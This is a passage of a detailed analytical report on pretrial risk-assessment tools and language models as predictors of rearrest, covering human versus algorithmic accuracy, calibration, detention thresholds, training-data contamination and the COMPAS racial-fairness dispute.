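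Lin and colleagues tested these points with 645 participants, who made 32,250 predictions about people in four sets of records. Participants gave probabilities, and the researchers counted anything above 50 percent as a "yes". Only some participants received feedback after each case. The table gives the share of correct answers for the Broward County defendants.

| Outcome | Base rate | Always answering "no" | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Researchers' own simple model |
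|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48 percent | 52 percent | 62 percent | 64 percent | 65 percent | 68 percent |
| New violent arrest | 11 percent | 89 percent | 60 percent | 83 percent | 89 percent | 89 percent |

The earlier result held up for predictions of any new arrest, but people did far worse at predicting arrests for violent crime. Those who got no feedback kept predicting too many arrests, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. COMPAS was 89 percent accurate, but always answering "no" would have been equally accurate, so a better test here is how well people and COMPAS rank defendants by risk.

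To test how well people could be ranked by risk with more information, the researchers used records of people assessed with the LSI-R and added ten facts to each description, on matters such as work and drinking. They then measured what share of the actual reoffenders were in the half of the group that each method rated riskiest. A random half would contain about 50 percent. Among people on probation in a southwestern state, participants' estimates captured 58 percent, the LSI-R 74 percent and the researchers' own statistical model 80 percent. The gaps were smaller in a midwestern group, where the figures were 57, 62 and 66 percent. The extra facts did not confuse the participants, who did about as well without them, but the model made better use of them.

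No judges took part in these experiments. The descriptions were tidier than real case files, which contain irrelevant and contradictory material. Lin and colleagues suspected that such material would widen the gap between people and tools, but they did not test this. Their result is consistent with a meta-analysis they cite, which covered 41 studies and found statistical methods reliably better than human judgment across a range of outcomes.

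### Real judges and parole boards

Judges seldom write down a probability when they decide whether to release someone, so researchers have to infer how well judges predict from whom they release. Suppose a judge releases a man with a 40 percent chance of rearrest and detains another with a 10 percent chance. Swapping them would leave the jail population unchanged and reduce the expected number of rearrests by 0.3. If a model finds many such pairs, a court could in theory reduce crime with the same number of people in jail, or jail fewer people with no increase in crime.

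Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. According to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), they trained their model on 758,027 cases to predict missed court dates and rearrests. The model was a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. They found that its predictions could in principle reduce both the jail population and crime. This result comes from a simulation that assumes courts would follow the model and relies on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges also see details missing from the records, which may be informative, such as a gang tattoo, or mostly noise, such as a defendant's demeanour.

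Laqueur and Copus did a similar study of New York parole, using a model that combined several statistical methods and 91 facts about each prisoner. They estimated that the board could have released more than twice as many people without raising the arrest rate, or released the same number and roughly halved arrests. Both estimates cautiously assume that prisoners who were refused parole were twice as risky as the model predicted.

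These gains are large, but they don't measure only how well board members predict. The board already had COMPAS scores, and a Vera Institute of Justice review of 168 refusals found that most of those prisoners had low scores. Critics accused the board of refusing parole because of the seriousness of the original crime, so such refusals may reflect its other aims rather than poor prediction. Heavy caseloads may also have contributed, since some commissioners had more than 1,000 cases each.

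The experiments test prediction alone, but their participants are lay people. The court studies involve real officials, whose decisions also reflect aims other than prediction. Together they make it likely that a decent tool ranks defendants better than an unaided judge does, although the size of the advantage is uncertain. Lin and colleagues suggest having judges record their own risk estimates and later telling them what happened. The county could use such estimates to measure the advantage directly, and could start recording them before it buys anything.

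### Language models with the standard facts

The most direct comparison of language models with both COMPAS and people is *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), by Mallari and colleagues. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo the question Dressel and Farid had put to people, about the same 1,000 Broward County defendants. The models received no example cases and had to answer yes or no. Their average accuracy was less than two percentage points below COMPAS's. The best model was almost as accurate as COMPAS, but only when the description included the defendant's race. All three models predicted reoffending too often.

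That is a respectable result for models that nobody had trained for the task, and it is close to what untrained people achieved. The models also gave the same answer as the majority of the human participants in 83 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model and the defendants' race. They agreed with COMPAS in only 60 to 67 percent. If a language model makes the same mistakes as people do, a judge gains little from it as a second opinion.

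Accuracy rose when the researchers included the COMPAS score or the human participants' answers in the prompt, and the COMPAS score helped more. A county that already uses the PSA should therefore check whether a language model adds information to the PSA score or only restates it.

The study could understate performance because its prompt was written for people and Mallari and colleagues did not try step-by-step reasoning. The yes-or-no answers also prevent a proper test of how well the predictions rank people by risk.

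*AgenticSimLaw* (January 2026) used survey records of 1,412 young Americans, 28 percent of whom were rearrested within three years. Conventional models trained on these records reached an AUC of at most 0.66 and an accuracy of at most 76 percent. The paper also tested GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three kinds of prompt. Their accuracy ranged from 34 to 71 percent, below the roughly 72 percent that would come from predicting no rearrest for everyone. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 71 percent under two of the prompts by always predicting no rearrest.

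Some smaller models scored higher, up to 77 percent, but each score came from a subset of 150 cases. With so few cases, chance can move a score by about seven points in either direction, so 77 percent is hard to tell apart from 72. The simulated courtroom debate scored barely higher than the best simple prompt.

A model that predicts reoffending too readily can have low accuracy even if it correctly ranks the riskiest people highest. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (October 2026) avoided this kind of problem by asking GPT-4o-mini to compare pairs of people, drawn from 1,003 arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC, in 2002 and 2003. When asked about each person separately, the model had predicted that nobody would reoffend.

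They first used an ordinary statistical model to sort the defendants into ten groups of similar predicted risk, then had the language model compare pairs only within each group. The language model therefore had to find differences that the ordinary model had missed, and it found none that helped in almost 100,000 comparisons. They showed it each pair in both orders because it slightly favoured whichever person came first.

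GPT-4o-mini relied mainly on criminal history, which is a sensible rule in general but did not predict rearrest among these defendants. The same method can find useful information. In a study of school algebra, the comparisons added some information beyond a pupil's earlier test score.

Two language models can differ widely in accuracy on the same task. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 0.88 on records of brain tumours, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 0.35, worse than guessing. Across the datasets, GPT-4o-mini's AUC ranged from 0.43 to 0.91. A good result with one model or on one county's records is therefore weak evidence about other models or other counties.

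All these tests used models that have since been replaced, and several used small, cheap versions, so the results do not show what the best current models can do. But better reasoning would improve predictions only if the facts contain useful information that the tested models missed, and the record of the older tools suggests that a short list of facts contains little of it.

### Language models with the full text

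Parole transcripts contain much more information. In 2026, Laqueur and Copus tested seven language models on 113 of them, and one of the models, GPT-5, predicted rearrest better than a conventional model. This is the best evidence so far that a language model might improve on the older tools, although GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions.

It matters how much 113 cases can establish. Suppose that 34 of these people had a new arrest and 79 did not, and that a model had an AUC of 0.70. A standard formula, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, gives the uncertainty. With A for the AUC, m for the number of people with the event and n for the number without it,

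SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two people with the event both score higher than one person without it, and Q₂ the chance that one person with the event scores higher than two without it. For these numbers, the standard error (SE) is about 0.056. The 95 percent interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or roughly plus or minus 0.11. The true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59, which is poor, to 0.81, which would beat every large independent study in the review by Fazel and colleagues.

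A comparison between two models is more precise if both assess the same people, because an unusually hard set of cases lowers both scores. If each model has a standard error of 0.056 and r is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the difference is 0.056 × √(2(1 − r)). With separate samples, r is 0 and the margin of error on the difference is about 0.16. With the same people, the margin is 0.11 if r is 0.5 and 0.07 if r is 0.8. GPT-5's lead would need to be about as large as the margin for the samples used before chance became an unlikely explanation.

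Testing seven models makes it more likely that the top score is partly due to luck. If all seven were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the top score would still be about 0.05 above the average. Choosing the best model on one set of cases and testing it on another corrects for this.

Fazel and colleagues cite guidelines that call for any new test to include at least 100 people who had the predicted outcome, about three times as many as in this example. The county's 1,000 files, with 200 rearrests, would narrow the margin of error on a single AUC to about 0.04. If the two tools' AUC estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the margin on a comparison with the PSA would be about the same, so even this test could miss a real improvement of 0.03.

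The parole study also varied both the model and the data. GPT-5 read the transcripts, while the conventional model used administrative data, so GPT-5's success may come from the extra information rather than from greater skill at prediction. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving GPT-5 only the 91 variables, or by training a conventional model on measures taken from the transcripts. The source of the gain matters to the county because its bail files contain no such transcripts.

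Some studies of written cases use human decisions as the standard. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on 150 cases with the decisions people had made. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, language models agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Neither kind of agreement shows that the models are accurate, because a model that perfectly copied New York's parole board would also copy its refusals of low-risk prisoners, and models that agree with one another may all be wrong in the same way.

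### Whether the model has already seen the answers

A test is weak evidence of a model's accuracy if the answers were in its training data. This was rarely a concern with the PSA, because its developers knew which records they had used. Companies seldom disclose everything in a language model's training data, which may include the Broward County records. Those records, including who had a new arrest, have been online since 2016.

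Bordt and Nori (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found that language models were trained on many popular public datasets, which can invalidate later tests that use those datasets. Their checks include giving a model some rows of a table and prompting it to continue. In some cases a model reproduced a dataset's overall statistics but not its individual rows, so good results on such a dataset may not come from memorised answers.

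A model may have seen the table in training even if it cannot recite it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that several models reproduced almost nothing of two famous datasets, on census incomes and Titanic passengers, although its other tests pointed to contamination. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models and tables, and none had checked for contamination despite using public data. It also cites evidence that contamination matters most when a table has meaningful labels. The COMPAS records have many such labels, including age, charge and prior convictions.

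GPT-4o probably had not memorized what happened to the Broward County defendants, because it would then have scored far above COMPAS. It could still have learned from the records, or from the many articles about them, which facts are associated with rearrest in that county. If so, its result would be a poor guide to its accuracy in a county that nobody has written about.

The safest test uses cases that the model cannot have seen. The county should choose unpublished files of defendants whose hearings took place after the model's training data end, and turn off any web search. It should also remove anything added to each file after the date of the bail hearing. A file that staff printed a year later may contain a note about a new arrest or a change of jail, and a language model will read that note. The older tools were less exposed to this problem because they take only a fixed set of facts.

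Ideally, the county would fix the model version and the prompt at the start and store the predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. It would also run the PSA on the same people and ask judges for their estimates. Stillwell and Harrington (2026) took a similar approach to court rulings in *Predicting the Court*, testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued on its merits in the US Supreme Court's October 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated how well.

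Such a test takes as long as the cases do, and the vendor may replace the model in the meantime. The county can then run the new version on the same stored files, provided the new version wasn't trained on those files or their outcomes. This is a good reason for the test contract to forbid the vendor from training on anything the county sends.

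## Checking the stated probabilities and setting a threshold

As the invented example of the county's test showed, the percentages shown to a judge can be wrong even when a model has a good AUC. Halving all the model's estimates would not change its AUC.

A model can rank people well and still give probabilities that are far off. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner asked language models whether people in US census records earned more than $50,000 a year. A chat version of Gemma 7B, a small Google model, ranked people better than a simple statistical model fitted to 1.5 million records, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.79. Yet it gave nearly everyone a high chance of earning that much, and only 37 percent of its answers were right.

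### How to make a calibration table

To check a model's stated probabilities, staff take past cases with known outcomes, group them by stated probability, and compare each group's average probability with the share of cases in which the predicted event happened. The county's table of 1,000 defendants is a calibration table with three groups, though researchers often use ten.

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group. For the county it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 20, or 4 percentage points. This small average comes entirely from a 20-point gap for the 200 people whom the judge is most likely to detain, so the county should look at the full table. A low error also doesn't make a model useful. A model that assigned every defendant the overall rate of 20 percent would have an error of zero, but it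 wouldn't help the judge distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

Few studies of the older tools include such a table. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure hospitals. Nine reported error rates such as false positives, and one reported calibration. Small samples may be part of the reason. The studies averaged 209 participants, so dividing them into ten groups would leave about 20 people in each. Many tools also give only points or a label, with no probability to check. Even for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, whose creators published a reoffending rate for each score, *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* describes considerable evidence on ranking but incomplete evidence on calibration.

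With a points-based tool, a court can still work out what each score has meant locally. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, did this for 7,077 PSA assessments in Multnomah County, Oregon. There, 14.5 percent of people with the lowest failure-to-appear score missed court, compared with 43.2 percent of those with the highest score, 6. The rate for people with a 5 was 43.6 percent, so a 6 did not indicate more risk than a 5. In two New Mexico districts, the rates for the lowest and highest scores were 10 and 51.5 percent, according to Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*. The New Mexico study covered only felony cases, which may explain some of the difference, but a 6 still does not correspond to the same risk in both places.

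### Moving a tool to a place with a different base rate

Suppose a developer builds a tool that is well calibrated in a place where 40 percent of defendants are rearrested, and a county where 20 percent are rearrested adopts it. The tool gives a defendant in that county a 60 percent chance of rearrest. The correct figure for the county is easiest to find with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

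In the first county, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67, for an average defendant and 60/40, or 1.5, for this defendant, so the facts in his file multiply the odds by 2.25. In the new county, the average odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.25 gives this defendant odds of 0.5625, which is a probability of 0.5625/1.5625, or 36 percent.

The calculation assumes that only the base rate differs. People who get rearrested must have the same mix of facts in their files in both places, and so must people who don't. A calibration table gives some indication of whether this holds. If the base rate were the only problem, every group's stated risk would be too high, and defendants with stated risks of 10 and 20 percent would have actual risks of about 4 and 9 percent. In the county's invented test, the estimates for those two groups were correct and only the 60 percent estimate was wrong, so the model's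 fault is instead that its highest estimates are too extreme.

OxRec, a tool that estimates the chance that a released prisoner will reoffend within one or two years, had this problem when researchers took it from Sweden to the Netherlands. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 9,072 Dutch prisoners. Within two years, 16 percent had reoffended violently, compared with 21 percent in Sweden, and the original formula predicted far more offences than occurred. It overestimated even more for Dutch people on probation, who reoffended less. The tool also ranked prisoners less accurately, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.76 in a Swedish test, so something besides the base rate had changed.

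The same error can affect one group within a county. *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* warns that a tool tested only on men will overestimate women's risk unless it adjusts for sex.

### Why most flags for rare violence are wrong

Suppose 2 percent of released defendants would be arrested for a violent offence before their cases end. A tool flags 70 percent of those people and 10 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 defendants, 20 would be arrested for such an offence, and the tool flags 14 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. So 14 of its 112 flags, or 12.5 percent, are correct.

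This hypothetical tool ranks people far better than existing pretrial tools. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal spread, its AUC would be about 0.90.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how good a flag would have to be. The likelihood ratio is the share of people with the event whom the tool flags, divided by the share of people without it whom the tool flags. Here it is 70/10, or 7. For a base rate π, the share of flags that are right is at least α only if

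likelihood ratio ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π].

Requiring half the flags to be right sets α to 0.5, which makes the first term 1. With a base rate of 2 percent, the second term is 98/2, so people who have the event must be 49 times as likely to be flagged as people who don't. The required ratio is about 32 at a base rate of 3 percent and 19 at 5 percent.

In the Broward County records, COMPAS rated 39.6 percent of people with a new violent arrest as high risk and 9.2 percent of the others, a ratio of 4.3. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach ratios of about 2 to 6. Because 17.3 percent of the people in the Broward records had a new violent arrest, 47 percent of those rated high risk had one. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3 percent, only 12 percent of those rated high risk would have one.

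Raising the cutoff increases the ratio but flags fewer of the people who go on to commit violence. Under the bell-curve assumption, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 would reach a ratio of 49 only at a cutoff that flagged one or two in every million of them. Restating the scores as better-calibrated percentages doesn't help either, because the same people stay at the top of the list.

These base rates come from released defendants, and the people judges detain may be more dangerous. Pollanen replies that doubling the rate from 3 to 6 percent would still require a ratio of about 16. That is convincing for defendants in general, but less so for a small group that has a much higher base rate and that a court can identify without the tool, such as people who have already attacked a witness in the same case.

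Field results for the PSA's violence flag support the general point. In the New Mexico study, the PSA flagged 13 percent of defendants, and about 6 percent of all defendants had new violent activity. Even if the flag had caught all of them, fewer than half the flags would have been right, and the true share was probably much lower. An earlier study in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, found an AUC of 0.57 for violence. For a yes-or-no flag, this means that the share flagged was only 14 percentage points higher among people who had new violent activity than among those who didn't. If the flag performed that way in the later study's two districts, about 12 percent of flags would be right, twice the base rate. Multnomah County calculated the flag for testing, and 485 of the 7,077 people received it, but local officials left it out of the reports to judges to avoid misinforming them. Lovins and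 Magnuson write that places using the PSA have consistently found the flag unreliable and prone to overstating the risk of violence.

A vendor can make the same kind of flag sound impressive by comparing flagged people with everyone else. *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), by the tool's developer, the Arnold Foundation, states that flagged defendants in Kentucky were 17 times more likely to be arrested for violence than unflagged ones. The flag covered 6 percent of those released. If the overall rate of violent arrest had been 2 percent, about 17 percent of flagged people and 1 percent of the rest would have been arrested for violence. The flag would distinguish usefully between the two groups, but about five out of six flagged people would not have been arrested for violence.

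### Choosing a threshold

Whether one correct flag in eight is good enough depends on what follows from a flag and how bad each kind of mistake is. Let M be the harm of releasing someone who then commits an offence, and W the harm of detaining someone who would not have. If p is the chance of an offence, detention does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W. The threshold is therefore

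p = W / (W + M).

If a missed offence and a needless detention are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a missed offence is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent. Detaining everyone with a 12.5 percent risk makes sense only for someone who thinks a missed offence is at least seven times as bad. A county has to choose these weights itself, but it can use the formula to work out which weights its threshold implies.

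The Dutch results show how much this choice matters. Fazel and colleagues corrected OxRec's percentages and then found its error rates for violent reoffending. The table applies those rates to 1,000 released prisoners.

| Threshold | Flagged | Flagged and reoffended violently | Flagged but did not | Not flagged but reoffended violently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 717 | 146 | 571 | 14 |
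| 30 percent | 69 | 19 | 50 | 141 |

The higher threshold wrongly flags 521 fewer people than the lower one but misses 127 more who reoffend violently. Someone who considers missing a violent reoffender more than about four times as bad as wrongly flagging a person should prefer the lower threshold.

A wrong flag also does less harm if the response is mild, so a threshold that is too low for detention could be reasonable for a phone call. Judges in Multnomah County use PSA scores to decide how closely to monitor people after release, not whom to detain. The monitoring ranges from no reporting to weekly phone calls and perhaps a monthly visit.

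The law gives limited guidance on how high a defendant's risk must be to justify detention, and Pollanen cites legal research that found no agreement on the question. Pollanen also cites a survey in which federal judges put "clear and convincing evidence", the federal standard for finding a defendant dangerous, at about 75 percent on average. The risk indicated by every violence flag described above is far below that. But Pollanen acknowledges that the comparison is only an analogy. The standard concerns how sure a court must be of a fact, and a court could be very sure that a defendant's risk is 20 percent.

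A judge who sees only a label such as "high risk" cannot tell whether the chance of reoffending is 12 percent or 60 percent, or who decided that it counts as high. In the Dutch version of OxRec, a 30 percent chance is the start of "high" for violent reoffending but only the start of "medium" for any reoffending. A COMPAS label compares a person with other people and does not imply a particular percentage.

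Pollanen proposes printing a warning beside violence flags that about one flag in nine is correct and that nine people would be detained to prevent one violent offence. These figures are based on a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3 percent, so each court would need to calculate its own. Severson and colleagues also recommend telling judges more about the uncertainty in the predictions, especially for violence. In the county's example, the report could show that 80 of 200 past defendants with the same estimate were rearrested.

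### How language models state probabilities

Language models make two kinds of error with probabilities, and a single model can make both. Overconfidence means giving estimates too close to 0 or 100 percent, and over-prediction means giving estimates that are too high on average.

Cruz and colleagues studied overconfidence in 17 models available in 2024, using five census tasks. They compared base models, which are trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and are the kind most people use. When the researchers used the probability a model gave each multiple-choice answer as the score, base models gave estimates bunched around 50 percent, while instruction-tuned models often gave estimates near 0 or 100. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, with an AUC of 0.86, but the base version was underconfident by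 7 percentage points on average and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 22.

Asking GPT-4o mini to state a probability as a number, instead of choosing an answer, cut its calibration error on the income task from 24 points to 5, while its AUC fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. Calibration improved for most instruction-tuned models, though hardly for Llama 3 70B. On every task at least one model was well calibrated, but not always the same one, so a county cannot choose a model by its calibration on another task.

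*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction tuning made three small open models more overconfident across dozens of languages, with little gain in accuracy. A training method that avoids treating each answer as completely certain reduced the problem. The study used quiz questions with known answers, which is a different task from predicting what a person will do.

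*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports much better results from newer models. After seeing descriptions and success rates for other AI agents, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often an agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. The models had good reference data and were estimating a success rate over many tasks instead of one person's future. Still, the result is a reason to try adding local rearrest rates to the county's prompt. This may not work, since lay people in the experiments by Lin and colleagues kept overestimating violence after hearing the base rate.

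*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* found that three language models predicted reoffending more often than it occurred among Broward County defendants, while COMPAS and the human participants predicted it at close to the actual rate of 47.6 percent. The language models gave no probabilities, so the study shows a tendency to over-predict but does not measure calibration. The same tendency would do more damage in a county where only 20 percent of defendants are rearrested.

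In other tests, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku erred in the opposite direction, sometimes predicting no rearrests at all. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the cases, so no standard correction will work everywhere.

Farber's pilot study of the HCR-20, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, compared three criminologists, each with at least eight years of experience, with the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available in September 2024. The experts and the models rated the same ten invented cases from 1 to 5. The models' ratings averaged 3.4 and the experts' averaged 2.8. The models' assessments mentioned past violence, drug use and mental disorder more often, while the experts gave more weight to recent progress. In one case, an expert pointed to six months of better impulse control, while Claude's assessment was high risk,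 based on the history of violence.

This is weak evidence of over-prediction. The people being rated were invented, so there are no outcomes to check the ratings against, and the experts may have been too lenient. The models also worked without the HCR-20 manual, which the experts were certified to use. Some of the published figures cannot be exact, since the study reports that 15 percent of the experts' 30 ratings were "low", which would be 4.5 ratings.

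None of these studies compares a current model's stated percentages with actual rearrests. The county's main evidence would be its own calibration table.

### Recalibrating on local outcomes

Recalibration replaces a model's stated percentages with ones that match local results. The simplest version uses the calibration table directly, so every "60 percent" in the county becomes "40 percent". Other methods map stated percentages to observed rates with a smooth curve or a series of steps that never goes down.

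Fazel and colleagues recalibrated OxRec for the Netherlands by lowering the baseline risk and shrinking the effect of the total score by about a quarter. They kept the original weights for the risk factors. Their formulas give a prisoner whose weighted factors add up to 0 a 32 percent risk of violent reoffending within two years in Sweden and a 22 percent risk in the Netherlands. For a total of 1, the risks are 65 and 41 percent. After recalibration, the predicted number of offences matched the actual number. They caution that recalibration is not enough if the individual risk factors work very differently in the new place, in which case developers may need to build a new tool.

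The same approach can work on language models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used 1,000 labelled examples to correct the confidence that small open models stated when rating texts. On one task, the best methods reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B from about 48 points to under 3, while a method that adjusts a single number reduced it only to about 18.

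Recalibration can change many decisions. If the county's judges had agreed to detain people with a risk above 50 percent, the uncorrected model would put 200 of the 1,000 defendants above that threshold, and the corrected model would put none above it. The model has to be corrected before the judges choose a threshold, or they will be applying a different threshold from the one they agreed on.

The county needs outcomes for released defendants, a fixed model and prompt, and a second set of files to test the correction on. It also needs enough cases in each group. If 80 of the 200 people in the top group were rearrested, the true rate for that group could plausibly be from 33 to 47 percent. The correction applies only to people like those whom judges released, and staff must check it again whenever the vendor changes the model.

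A sample of 1,000 files is far too small to validate predictions of rare violence. At a base rate of 2 percent, it would contain about 20 violent arrests. Guidelines recommend 100 events for a validation study, so the county would need about 5,000 files.

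## Choosing between measures of racial fairness

When a county compares a tool's calibration and error rates for Black and white defendants, the tool can look fair by one measure and unfair by the other, as COMPAS did in 2016. Researchers who studied the COMPAS dispute proved that the two measures conflict in almost any real population, whatever kind of tool makes the predictions.

### The dispute over COMPAS

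*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article for the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica, argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. It began with two arrests for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and whose record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old white man who had stolen tools from a shop, and had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

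Two cases prove little, but the reporters also analyzed thousands of people's scores and published their data and method. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people it had assessed before trial. They matched these people to later criminal records by name and date of birth, then checked 400 cases and found that just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. The final comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

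| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51 percent | 39 percent |
| False positive rate | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| False negative rate | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| Positive predictive value | 63 percent | 59 percent |
| New arrest among people with low scores | 35 percent | 29 percent |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

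Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias, based on the measure in the fourth row. Defendants with a medium or high score were arrested again about equally often in both races. If anything, these scores were wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp supported the company's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed the data and found that white and Black defendants with the same general risk label were arrested again at nearly the same rate. The rates were 53 percent for white and 56 percent for Black defendants with medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent for those with high scores. The AUCs were also nearly equal. Labels for violence matched less closely. In the high group, 38 percent of white and 47 percent of Black defendants were arrested again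 for a violent offence. By this standard, the violence score understated the recorded risk of Black defendants, although the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, sex and score.

Some of their other objections are weaker. They argued that ProPublica should also have tested a stricter cutoff that counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending. But at that cutoff, the false positive rates fall to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, and the ratio between them grows. They also pointed out that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people on probation and parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. It is fair to criticize Broward County for using the scores before trial, but that is a poor reason not to test how they performed there.

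Neither side noticed a mistake in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which the county had assessed people and found some after 1 April 2014. ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so those people could not have been followed for two full years. The reporters had dropped people assessed after the cutoff who had no new arrest, but kept the 998 who had one. Without those 998, the two-year rearrest rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

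ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rates stay the same because they count only people with no new arrest, and all 998 had one. The false negative rates hardly change because the 998 had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. But the positive predictive value, Northpointe's preferred measure, falls to 55 percent for Black defendants and 49 percent for white defendants. This means COMPAS was wrong about flagged people more often than either side had thought, and the racial gap on this measure grows from about 4 points to 6.

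Many researchers reused ProPublica's files without checking them. The 1,000 Broward County defendants in the later tests of lay people and language models had a base rate of 48 percent, which is probably too high for the same reason.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a group has N people, and a share p of them will have a new arrest. The tool flags all of these except the share it misses, the false negative rate (FNR), so it makes N × p × (1 − FNR) correct flags. If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate (FPR). N cancels out, leaving

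FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the COMPAS figures. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 40 percent.

| | Base rate 50 percent | Base rate 30 percent |
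|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40 percent | 17 percent |

A designer could give both groups a false positive rate of 40 percent and keep their false negative rates equal. But a flag would then be correct 60 percent of the time in the first group and only 39 percent in the second, and a judge who knew this would have good reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the person's group.

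In Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, so a tool whose flags were equally accurate for both groups could not also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova calculated that if flags were correct 59 percent of the time for both groups, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate would require COMPAS to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent.

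Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, where no cutoff is involved. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the event get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the event get the same average score in both groups.

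A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who have the event and y the average score of those who don't. Then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to

y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x).

Suppose a tool flags 60 percent of the people who reoffend in each of two groups, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. Its false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend but are flagged anyway, is then 40 percent in a group with a base rate of 50 percent, and 17 percent in a group with a base rate of 30 percent. As long as the first two shares equal each other and are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can match across different base rates only if both shares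 are 100 percent and the false positive rate is zero, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also showed that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to judges who estimate risk without a tool, so they face the same conflict even if nobody has recorded their estimates and measured it.

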